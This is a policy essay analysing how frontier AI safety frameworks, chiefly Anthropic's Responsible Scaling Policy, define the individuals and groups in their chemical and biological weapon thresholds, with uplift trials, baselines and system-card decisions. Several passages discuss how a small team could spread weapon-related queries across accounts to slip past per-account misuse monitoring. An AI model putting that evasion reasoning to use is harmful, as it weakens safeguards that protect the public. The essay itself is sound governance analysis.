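# Individuals, Groups and Team Size in the Capability Thresholds of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

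## Capability thresholds, threat actors and why the number of people matters

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy published by a company that builds highly capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. It states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write one, four more joined them later, and twelve companies had published theirs by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

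Nearly all the frameworks cover the misuse of models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to mount cyberattacks. Both involve people who want to do harm, so a developer has to decide which people it has in mind. The same model would help a beginner working alone, a handful of friends and a government laboratory in different ways. Developers tend to describe such people by their education or money, and often leave their number vague.

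### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers could instead base thresholds on the amount of computation used in training or the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Most use capabilities because they are more directly related to the danger than computation is and easier to measure than probabilities.

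A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-step rule in which the developer adds safeguards, then judges whether the model with those safeguards is safe enough to train further or release. For example, if tests show that a model can coach a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network, the developer might block such requests, watch accounts for attempts to get around the block, and guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft.

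The term "threat actor" comes from security work. The first definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is "An individual or a group posing a threat." This covers both a lone student and an extortion gang of forty, so a developer who uses the term without qualification has not specified how many people are involved.

Uplift is how much better a threat actor does with the model than without it. If a student completes four stages of a ten-stage project without the model and six with it, the student's uplift is two stages. Not all researchers use the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In safety work, "uplift" usually means a gain in human capability that might create or increase a risk.

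The usual way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which some participants have access to the model and others do not. Amazon describes this method in its framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for never specifying how much uplift counts as "material". In such trials, a "group" with access to the model is a set of participants whose results the researchers pool, and each participant may have worked alone rather than in a team.

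The baseline is what the same threat actor could do without the model. For the student above, that might be what they could do with a search engine and a university library. Developers disagree about which tools to allow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), in May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was available at the time. A fixed year keeps the comparison consistent but becomes outdated. With a moving baseline, if every new model adds only a little to the last one, no single model looks alarming, but the total help can still grow a great deal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same objection to comparing new models with older ones.

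That dispute is about tools and information, but a baseline also includes people. Someone who can ask a colleague a question has a different baseline from someone who cannot, even if both have the same search engine.

### Four attributes of an actor

The Frontier Model Forum summarizes its members' biological thresholds as concerning "individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise". This phrase roughly indicates the attackers' skill but not their funding, and it could cover any number of people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every description of an attacker in the twelve frameworks as they stood in April 2026. Some developers use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and several, including Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no attacker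 for weapons or cyberattacks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), by Pistillo of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviews a similar but wider criticism that loosely defined thresholds make poor triggers because readers can interpret them differently.

Four attributes are enough to sort out most of the wording.

Headcount is the number of people who take part.

Skill is what those people know and can do. Zhang divides it into skill with AI systems and prior knowledge of the harmful field. Following Ouagrham-Gormley's study of weapons programs, Zhang also distinguishes novices, who have only a general education, from sub-experts, who have advanced theory but no practical experience of such work, and experts, who have both. The sub-expert category matters because much practical knowledge is never written down in textbooks, and people learn it by doing the work or working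 alongside someone who does.

Resources are money, equipment and time. Zhang separates what an actor already controls from what it could buy, and shows how widely spending varies. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 each. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's dollars on its program.

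Organization is how the people work together: whether anyone leads, whether members have fixed roles, whether the effort would survive somebody's departure.

Three invented actors show how the attributes come apart.

| Actor | Headcount | Skill | Resources | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rich expert | 1 | Deep, in one field | Several million dollars | None |
| Five poor students | 5 | Basic, and much the same in each | A few thousand dollars | Informal |
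| A funded institute | 60 | Deep, in several fields | Several million dollars a year | Departments, managers, written records |

One attribute can also change while the others stay the same. If four of the students left and the fifth kept all the money, headcount would fall from five to one, but skill and money would hardly change. If the rich expert had an ordinary salary instead, only resources would change. If an equally rich heir who left school at sixteen replaced the expert, skill would fall sharply and resources would stay the same. The five students could also improve their organization without adding people or money by appointing a leader, dividing the work into roles and keeping a shared record of what failed.

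These attributes tend to occur together, since money buys staff and a large staff needs managers, but they are worth separating because the exceptions include some of the actors that worry developers most. Zhang describes two such actors. One is a radicalized graduate researcher working alone, with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to spend. The other is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, rented infrastructure, little knowledge of its target and a plan that will last about a week. Zhang places them at broadly similar levels of overall capability, and a label such as "moderately capable" would cover both, even though the researcher needs help with planning and logistics and the gang needs information about its target.

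Zhang's scale combines headcount and organization. The lowest tier is one person, or a cluster of two to four, doing every job. The next tiers are roughly four to twelve people under an informal leader, twelve to thirty with defined roles, thirty to a hundred under a central command, and institutions of a hundred or more whose knowledge outlasts any member. The scale draws on a typology that Kilberg applied to 254 cases from a database of terrorism between 1970 and 2007, and it seems sensible for sorting terrorist groups. However, its lowest tier is too coarse for interpreting capability thresholds, because it includes both a lone actor and a team of four, and the phrase "individuals or groups" already leaves the difference between them open.

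### What extra people bring, and what they cost

Most obviously, another person adds labour. Two people can do separate tasks at the same time, provided that neither task has to wait for the other. Varied skills often help more, because many projects stop at a single step that nobody in the team understands. A newcomer who understands that step may contribute more than ten hard workers who don't. Five students from the same course can do more work than one of them, but they don't know much more. Extra people also catch mistakes, since a second reader can notice a slip that the first has read past many times, if the second reader knows enough to recognize it.

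Zhang lists further advantages of larger groups, including specialization, recovery after a failed attempt, passing on knowledge and running several lines of work in parallel. Zhang also cites a 2008 study by Asal and Rethemeyer that links the size and connectedness of terrorist organizations to the lethality of their attacks. The study compares organizations, so it gives little guidance on the difference between one person and three. The link could also exist partly because successful groups attract members.

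Zhang's account of organizational capacity covers only its benefits. Any joint effort also has drawbacks, and secrecy makes them worse. An ordinary employer can advertise for a specialist, but someone planning a crime must find a person who has the skill, shares the aim and will keep quiet. The planner must also reveal part of the plan before knowing whether that person can be trusted. Specialists are the hardest to recruit, since people with rare skills usually have careers to lose.

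Larger teams also have to do more work to coordinate. Five people form ten pairs, any of which can have a misunderstanding, and twelve people form sixty-six. Roles and a chain of command reduce the number of conversations needed, but some members then have to spend their time managing.

Larger groups are also more exposed. Any member may boast, quarrel, lose a phone or go to the police, and every message between members leaves a trace that an investigator might find. A lone actor avoids most of these risks, which partly explains why anyone would attempt a large project alone, but has nobody to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

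Adding people increases both the gains and the costs, so there is no general rule for which team size is most dangerous. A team may do best to recruit only until it has every skill it needs. If so, the important fact about a small team is which skill it lacks, and that cannot be determined from headcount alone.

### What the description of the actor decides

The description of the threat actor determines whom evaluators recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial that compared access to a pre-release model with access to the internet. The threshold concerned people who are not subject-matter experts, so the researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. They invited more than 7,000 people, received over 2,000 registrations, checked every registrant by hand and ended with 527 usable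 red teams (testers who play the attacker). The registration survey asked about degrees, coursework, experience with language models, citizenship, age and affiliation. These questions all concern one person's background, and the researchers defined skill in the most detail.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) sorted its volunteers in a similar way. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience took on coding tasks, usually one each. This design can show how much a model helps novices, but it doesn't directly measure how much the same model would help three people who divide a project among themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges this gap and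 argues that anyone worried about groups or institutions also needs to understand uplift in group settings. Zhang suggests tests that last several sessions and let participants split the work, since testing one person in one sitting may understate what an organized actor can achieve.

The description also determines the baseline. To measure uplift for a team, evaluators need a comparison team of the same size and mix of skills, working without the model. Comparing an assisted team with an unassisted individual would count the teammates' help to one another as uplift from the model. Testing only lone novices can understate uplift, because they may lack so many skills that they fail even with the model's help, while a team missing one specialist might succeed with the same help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that industry thresholds often do not specify whether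 a novice or an expert is using the model, which can lead developers to underestimate the risk from experts.

The choice of threat actor also affects which safeguards matter most. If the feared actor is one beginner, a developer can concentrate on refusing dangerous requests and spotting suspicious patterns in a single account. Five people can spread their questions over five accounts, none of which may look suspicious. An institute with money and staff might try to steal the model weights, in which case the developer's own security becomes the main defence. Google DeepMind already reasons this way in its framework, which treats the actors who would gain most from CBRN help as unlikely to have the means to steal a model. That argument depends on those actors having limited resources, and it would be weaker if "low to medium resourced" included a large, well-organized group.

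AI complicates the tradeoff between the benefits and drawbacks of working in a larger group. Until now, someone who needed a skill had to learn it, buy it or recruit a person who had it. A model that supplies the skill might spare its user the search for a recruit, the meetings and the risk of an informer. The advantage may be smaller than it seems, because a company that hosts a model can monitor what its customers ask, and because some work still requires people to do it physically. Zhang argues that a single actor or small cluster cannot have the advantages of a larger organization, however sophisticated its members. Whether that still holds when a model takes the place of a member is an empirical question.

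This raises two questions. What size of actor, if any, do the developers' frameworks specify? And what happens to uplift, and to the thresholds that depend on it, when an AI system can do the work of a collaborator the actor would otherwise have to recruit?

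## Anthropic's threshold for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a capability threshold for existing types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The policy gives no size for these groups. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). In the documents it publishes with its models, Anthropic calls this level CB-1. The next level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and a well-resourced team.

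The phrase "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" does not make clear whether a model has crossed the threshold if tests show that it gives real help to three graduates working together but too little to any one of them alone. It is also unclear whether three graduates in different subjects still have a "basic" background between them, or whether thirty graduates would count as a group in the same sense as three.

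### How the wording changed

The phrase dates from version 2.0, which Anthropic (2024) adopted in October 2024, and is unchanged in version 3.4, although the text around it has changed.

In 2024 the threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and Anthropic described in an appendix how it would judge whether a model had crossed it. The company would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It would assume that the attackers had funding, up to a year of time and no specialized expertise at the start. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept these assumptions and labelled the threshold CBRN-3. In its footnotes, Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Anthropic also kept a confidential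 list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

The assumptions specify the attackers' skill and time, and mention money without giving an amount, but they don't specify how many attackers there are. In a year, one person can do at most twelve months of work, three people can do 36, and thirty people can do 360. Members of a group can also each learn something different. The baseline is therefore much higher for a large group than for a lone actor, and Anthropic did not say which it meant.

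A smaller inconsistency concerned whether attackers must complete every stage. In the main table of versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic wrote that they must "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but in the appendix it wrote of obtaining, producing "or" deploying one. If help with a single stage is enough, a model could cross the threshold even if it leaves a lone beginner far short of a working weapon. If attackers must complete every stage, a lone beginner needs much more help, and a group that can divide the stages becomes the more likely actor.

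Version 3.4 uses only "and". Its threshold no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and the chemical or biological weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The appendix is gone, along with its comparison with 2023 and its assumptions about funding and a year of time. A comparison with 2023 remains in a footnote to the novel-weapons threshold. The newer text is vaguer in one respect, because it doesn't specify whether the lone graduate still has the money and the year that the 2025 text assumed. Anthropic's changelog records no change to this threshold after version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, so the new wording probably dates from then.

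### Whether the model must help both kinds of actor

The phrase "help individuals or groups" can be read in two ways. It could mean that a model crosses the threshold only if it can help both lone actors and groups, just as a clinic that can treat adults or children can normally treat both. Or it could mean that helping either is enough, just as a rule against selling knives to children or drunks forbids selling to either.

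The readings give different results only when a model helps one kind of actor and not the other. A model might fill some of a beginner's gaps and leave others open, so that a lone graduate still fails but three graduates, who cover the remaining gaps for one another, succeed. Or it might mainly supply breadth, which a mixed group already has, and so help a lone actor a great deal and the group only a little. In both cases someone who could not have built a weapon before now can, yet a developer that read the threshold as requiring help to both kinds of actor could declare the model below it.

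Anthropic's stated reason for the threshold, however, applies to groups as well as individuals. In versions 2.0 and 2.2, it warned that far more actors might become able to do damage of this kind, and newly capable groups would add to their number just as newly capable individuals would. The procedure in version 2.2 is also consistent with counting groups. To keep its lighter safeguards, Anthropic had to map the most likely and most serious threats, including the actors behind them, and make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat that carried a substantial amount of risk. It would not have met that standard if it had ruled out lone actors but ignored small teams.

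Anthropic wrote "and/or" about the weapons but only "or" about the actors. I give this difference little weight, because the only consistent way to apply it would be to exclude a model that helps both individuals and groups, which nobody could want.

### Whose background has to be basic

"Basic technical backgrounds" could describe each member of a group, so that no member has more than an ordinary degree, or it could describe the group's pooled knowledge. The two readings are equivalent for a lone actor but can differ widely for a group. Graduates in biology, engineering and computing each have a basic background, but together they know far more than any one of them.

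The wording suggests that "basic technical backgrounds" describes each member of a group, because the example of undergraduate degrees can only apply to individual people. Anthropic also described a team by its members' skills elsewhere in version 2.2, where its threshold for state programs involved "a team of people with skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists".

The pooled reading has some support in the old appendix, where Anthropic assumed that the attackers had "no initial specialized expertise". "Specialized" must mean something beyond a first degree, because Anthropic's example of a basic background is a single biology graduate. A biologist and an engineer working together would therefore not have specialized expertise just because each has a first degree.

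If the phrase applies to every member of a group, the threshold excludes some mixed groups that are plausible threat actors. For example, four graduates and a friend with a doctorate in a relevant field would fall outside it, because one member has more than a basic background. They would also fall outside the novel-weapons threshold, which assumes a program with millions of dollars. Yet a model might greatly help a group with one specialist and several untrained helpers. If only most members needed to have basic backgrounds, the group would fall within the threshold, but Anthropic does not say how many specialists would then be too many.

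### "Relatively small teams"

The threshold does not limit the size of a group, and versions 2.0 and 2.2 contained only indirect hints about the size Anthropic had in mind. A model that crossed the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic's list of these attackers included terrorist organizations and organized cybercrime groups, which can have hundreds of members. It left out state programs that target the company specifically and about ten other actors with state-level resources, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. The list concerns theft, so it does not define "groups" in the threshold, but it suggests that Anthropic set its upper limit by what an actor could already do, not by its number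 of members.

Version 3.4 comes closer to specifying a group size. Its table pairs each threshold with the safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that neither use of the product nor theft of the model would much raise the chance of "individual users and relatively small teams" causing a catastrophe.

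The two phrases in the row can naturally be read as describing the same people, in which case "groups" means relatively small teams. The rest of the table gives this reading some support, because the attackers become larger and better supported from one row to the next, and small teams fit the bottom row. Safeguards for novel weapons have to hold against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", and safeguards for AI that automates research have to hold against any team of users, including one backed by a leading state. Anthropic also writes in an appendix that it now prefers to define safeguards by the argument a developer should make and the sorts of actors that argument should address, so it probably chose its words here deliberately.

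Even so, the phrase doesn't set an upper limit on team size, because Anthropic does not specify what "relatively" is relative to. Thirty people are a small team compared with a state laboratory but a large one compared with a lone user. The phrase also describes whom the safeguards must stop, and the people whose success would trigger those safeguards may also include others.

The two descriptions also limit different things, since the threshold restricts only the attackers' education and the safeguard only their number. Five professional chemists are a relatively small team, so a developer has to show that its safeguards would hold against them, although they are too well trained to count towards the threshold. Thirty graduates may count towards the threshold, but a developer could argue that its safeguards need not hold against them. If the thirty have no money, they are not the well-resourced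 team of the novel-weapons threshold either, so a large, poor and modestly educated group falls into a gap between the rows.

That gap is partly theoretical, because a filter on a model's answers that stops a lone user will often stop a member of a group of thirty too. But a larger group can make more attempts to bypass it, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for stronger safeguards against well-staffed attackers.

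Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendations in this column regardless of what other companies do. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects to meet the recommended standard continuously but cannot guarantee this.

### One graduate, three graduates and thirty

The table below shows which groups fall within the phrase under three readings. The thirty people are all graduates, in many different subjects.

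| Actor | Each member's background is basic, any size | The pooled background is basic, any size | Each member's background is basic, small teams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graduate | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Three graduates in different subjects | Counts | Doubtful | Counts |
| Thirty graduates in many subjects | Counts | Does not count | Probably does not count |

The lone graduate counts on every reading, as long as helping one kind of actor is enough. If Anthropic required a model to help both lone actors and groups, a model that helped only the lone graduate or only the group of three would stay below the threshold.

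The three graduates are the most important case, because such a group is easy to form and the readings disagree about it. On the pooled reading, the group could fall outside the threshold because its members studied different subjects, even though they met as students and have never worked in a laboratory. The pooled reading also treats thirty graduates of the same course more strictly than three graduates of different ones, since the thirty share one basic background. That seems a poor way to sort dangerous groups from harmless ones, although it does reflect that variety matters more than numbers.

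A group of thirty graduates fits the threshold's description if the only test is each member's education. But few people would describe the group as a whole as having a basic technical background, because it could organize itself like a small research institute. Its members would still lack practical experience, as beginners do, and thirty people who have never done a task may be no better at it than three. A model that supplied some of that experience could make a real difference to them.

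Version 3.4 is probably best read as saying that helping either an individual or a group is enough to meet the threshold, that each member's background must be basic, and that a group of about three certainly counts while a group of thirty might not. The evidence for the first two points is fairly good, but the only evidence for the third is the word "relatively".

### What Anthropic decided about its own models

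Anthropic already acts as though its strongest models are over this threshold. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the document of test results published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In summarizing the decision, it described CB-1 as concerning the synthesis of non-novel weapons and did not describe the person being helped. It mentioned actors only when it added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced ones.

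Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models as of 15 July. According to a Benzinga article on Webull, Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly assist "relevant threat actors" in creating, obtaining or deploying chemical or biological weapons. "Relevant" refers to the actor described in the policy, which is an individual or a group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* uses the same expression for the novel-weapons threshold, which concerns a very different actor, so the expression doesn't specify the number of people.

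Anthropic may not have needed to choose between individuals and groups. Version 2.2 required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. The phrases "treats as" and "acting as though" match that rule. Under it, Anthropic would only have to be unable to rule out the danger from one kind of actor, without finding out whether three people gain more than one person does.

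*CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes, gives a more specific reason. It summarizes the April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 because it saves even experts substantial time and is good at combining knowledge from different fields. The notes are second-hand and may not match Anthropic's own emphasis. If they are right, the time saved for experts is weak evidence of how much the model helps people with a first degree. Its skill at combining fields should help a lone graduate more than a team of three graduates in different subjects, who can already combine their knowledge.

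Public evidence does not show whether Anthropic's CB-1 trials tested beginners alone or in teams. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, describes several tests with human participants, but these concerned CB-2. MCNAIR refers to "expert and non-expert red-teaming", which can be done by one person or several. Once a company accepts that its models have passed CB-1, it has less reason to run new trials with beginners, because the results would not change its safeguards.

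One argument in the August report does depend on how many people are involved. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, describes a fault that, from May 2025 to April 2026, let about 50,000 contractors use Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology. The contractors rated and wrote training material, and only the firms that supplied them had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own testing. It also reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes sustained use over weeks.

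This was close to the danger Anthropic had in mind when it wrote the threshold. In the changelog to version 2.2, Anthropic explained that the CBRN-3 threat involves large numbers of people with access to unguarded models. The argument about weeks of use is reasonable for a lone contractor, but less so for a team. If a project needed 300 exchanges, one person might spread them over six weeks. Five people who divided them evenly would need 60 each and, at the same pace, would finish in little more than a week. A reviewer looking for a long campaign by one person could miss a project split this way.

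The volume of use isn't reassuring either. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each, so plenty of them used the models for long enough. Most of the reassurance has to come from the search of the transcripts, which might also miss a team that had divided up its questions. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since rud.is reports that it plans to keep data from its most capable models for thirty days to detect harmful work spread over many requests, but it is easier to link requests from one account than requests from the separate accounts of five friends.

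### The case for leaving the phrase open

There are good reasons not to write a number into the threshold. If the limit were five, a developer could release a model with weaker safeguards because it helped groups of six but not five. A numerical limit would also misclassify many groups, because the skill a team lacks matters more than its size. Anthropic would need trials of teams of different sizes to defend any particular number, and hardly anyone has run such trials.

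Anthropic could add that it never used the phrase as its working test. The confidential list of capabilities in version 2.2 was more precise, and the company had a reason to keep it secret. The number of people involved also makes almost no practical difference now for Anthropic's most capable models, because the company applies its ASL-3 protections to them whether it is worried about one graduate or ten.

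In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way round it. If a model is obviously risky but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. If he is right, a more exact definition of "groups" would have little effect on what Anthropic does. Mowshowitz would rather companies honoured their thresholds even when they thought a particular case should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

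These arguments are strong for the size of the group but weak for the other two ambiguities. Anthropic could say that help to either an individual or a group is enough, and that "basic" refers to each member's education, without running a trial, revealing a secret or choosing a number. It made a similar clarification in April 2026. After readers pointed out that its threshold for automated research could be read in two ways, Anthropic (2026) published a version specifying which reading it intended.

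For now, a member of Anthropic's staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" under version 3.4. Version 2.2 gave the officer the same power, but in a footnote Anthropic also committed to trying to clarify any unintentional ambiguity in the next update. Version 3.4 omits that commitment. The officer's reading would matter most for a model near the threshold, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one that helps three graduates working together but does little for one. If the officer decided that such a model was below CB-1, outsiders would have no agreed definition of "groups" to use in disputing the decision.

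## Anthropic's threshold for a well-resourced team that lacks a top specialist

Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns a team that has money and trained scientists but lacks a world-leading specialist. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic adopted this definition in May 2026. It had first added a threshold above the one for people with basic backgrounds about fourteen months earlier, and that version concerned a government attacker.

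### From a state program to a team

Anthropic has described the attacker in three ways since then.

| Version | Attacker | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | "moderately resourced state programs" | "substantially uplift" their ability to develop weapons |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" | "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
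| 3.3 (May 2026) | "a well-resourced team" | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit a top specialist |

The 2025 wording is from Anthropic's summary of that update. The other two are from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Versions 3.0 and 3.4 (both 2026). The Version 3.4 changelog lists no change to this threshold after May.

A state program can have hundreds of staff, its own laboratories and no reason to fear its own police. It can also offer a specialist a legal job, or order one to take part. The scientists Anthropic had in mind for such a program in version 2.2 had the skills of entry-level PhD biologists, similar to the recent PhDs in today's text. Anthropic has since removed the government from the threshold, and with it the team's easiest way of finding somebody better qualified.

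The February 2026 wording was the broadest. Any threat actor could count and the "expert-backed" team was only an example, so a lone expert would have met the description if the model helped them enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept this wording in April. In May Anthropic moved the team from the example into the definition, which leaves out a person working alone. It also changed "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced". Version 3.0 put no figure on "moderately", so it is unclear whether Anthropic now means a team with more money or only chose a different adjective.

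Anthropic lowered the level of harm the weapon must threaten at the same time as it narrowed the kind of attacker and the kind of help the threshold covers. Version 3.0 required damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the current footnote requires consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19.

### What the current definition requires

To meet the threshold, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the primary barrier to developing novel weapons. "Functionally" suggests that the model doesn't need to know everything the specialist knows, as long as the team gets as far as it would have with the specialist's help.

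This test differs from "significantly help". If a model saves a team six months but the team still can't finish without the specialist, many people would call that significant help, yet the model has not replaced the specialist. Anthropic does not specify how reliably the team must succeed, so a team that "could" complete the project might succeed once in twenty attempts or half the time.

The phrase "primary barrier" makes the definition depend on whether scarce expertise is the team's main obstacle. If the main obstacle is instead practical laboratory skill or access to materials, a model that perfectly replaced the specialist would leave the team stuck, so it would not cross the threshold. A model that removed the actual obstacle might not cross it either, because that obstacle is not scarce expertise.

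Anthropic describes the team in a footnote, giving the example of a program with millions of dollars to spend and "support from recent PhD's" who trained at leading institutions. It means "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors", so the threshold should not be tested against an imaginary team with every possible advantage. The footnote gives no headcount, though the plural implies at least two PhDs, and "support from" could mean that they are members of the team or only advisers.

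The money gives a rough idea of the team's size. If each scientist costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, $3 million would employ five people for three years, with nothing left for equipment, and $9 million would employ fifteen. Salaries vary a great deal, and devoted members of a sect might work unpaid, but the example suggests a team of between a handful and a few dozen people. Such a team is rich compared with nearly all the terrorist plots in Zhang's survey, but poor compared with Aum Shinrikyo.

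The missing colleague is "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", and a further footnote gives hundreds as an example of that number. If 300 people in the world could fill the role and one in a thousand would agree to do it, there is only about a one in four chance that even one willing specialist exists, and the team would still have to find that person. If 30,000 people could do the job, about thirty would be willing at the same rate. A team with millions of dollars can hire recent graduates fairly easily but may not be able to hire this specialist at all.

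Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year keeps the baseline from moving, but Anthropic gives 2023 only as an example, so it could choose another year.

### The value of one absent colleague

When a threshold depends on uplift, somebody has to decide how big a difference is serious. Anthropic avoids that decision by comparing the model's help with that of a top specialist. The comparison can be illustrated with three identical teams, each with $5 million and four recent PhDs. The first has only the AI models of 2023 and fails. The second has those models, also recruits the specialist, and succeeds. The third has no specialist but uses the new model. If the third team does as well as the second, the new model has made up for the missing specialist and crossed the threshold.

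This approach fits the idea that a team's most important characteristic is the skill it lacks. It also makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect than it looks, because the imagined team already has money and competent staff and the model only has to supply the missing expertise. A model could therefore be of little use to a beginner working alone and still cross CB-2.

The drawback is that the definition covers only teams that lack one such specialist. One of the few hundred specialists, working alone on an ordinary salary, would have the expertise that Anthropic treats as scarce but lack everything else, including assistants, colleagues from neighbouring fields and someone to write software. A model that did all of that work would not cross CB-2, because there is no team and no missing specialist, or CB-1, because the expert's background isn't basic. Anthropic could reasonably answer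 that very few such people exist and that hardly any of them want to kill anyone, but teams with millions of dollars and a plan to cause a pandemic are also very rare.

The threshold is harder to apply to a team that lacks two specialists. A model that can replace both crosses it, because the model could also help a team that lacked only one. If the model can replace only one of them, a team with neither still fails, but a team that already has the other succeeds. Whether the model crosses the threshold then depends on whether Anthropic considers the second team realistic. It may not, since Anthropic treats recruiting even one of the world's leading few hundred experts as the main obstacle. This case could be common, because the definition covers everything from design to deployment and a leading expert in one stage may know little about another.

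Other teams have all the expertise they need but lack people or time. A model that let five people do the work of fifteen, or cut three years' work to one, would make a project cheaper and harder to detect. This kind of help could have counted under the 2025 wording, "substantially uplift", or the February 2026 wording, "significantly help", but the current definition, read strictly, excludes it. Anthropic may still consider speed in practice, because MCNAIR describes the company's assessment as testing whether models can replace "or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers.

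### Why Anthropic changed the threshold

Anthropic explains in its changelog that the May revision would "better track the threat model of concern", which it set out in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI changes little for them in that area, but AI could help even these groups make novel weapons that they could not make before.

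If such a group lacks an outstanding scientist, a threshold about supplying that scientist's expertise tracks the danger more closely than one about help in general. The February wording was also too broad, because almost any good research assistant will "significantly help" a team of PhDs. Someone reading it literally might have decided that a model crossed the threshold by speeding up the team's reading and calculations.

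In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the lack of a brilliant virologist might hold a team back, but objects that Anthropic now presumes that this is the only bottleneck that counts and that a novel pathogen really does require such a person. He says the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, which weakens the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, another commentary on LessWrong, also concludes that Anthropic raised the bar. Both object that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy.

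They are right about the label, since Anthropic changed the attacker, the help and the harm. "Strictly harder" goes slightly too far, because the new threshold requires less harm. A model that let a team cause as much harm as COVID-19 without its specialist would cross the threshold now but would not have in February. Still, the kind of help that counts is much narrower, and that probably matters more. The timing was also unfortunate. The new definition took effect on 26 May, and Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days later. This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to suit the model, but Mowshowitz argues that the bar for changing rules should be especially high when a decision is pending.

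Anthropic has not restored the old wording. In version 3.4, published in July, it revised its research-automation threshold in response to issues that had come up in discussion, but did not change this one.

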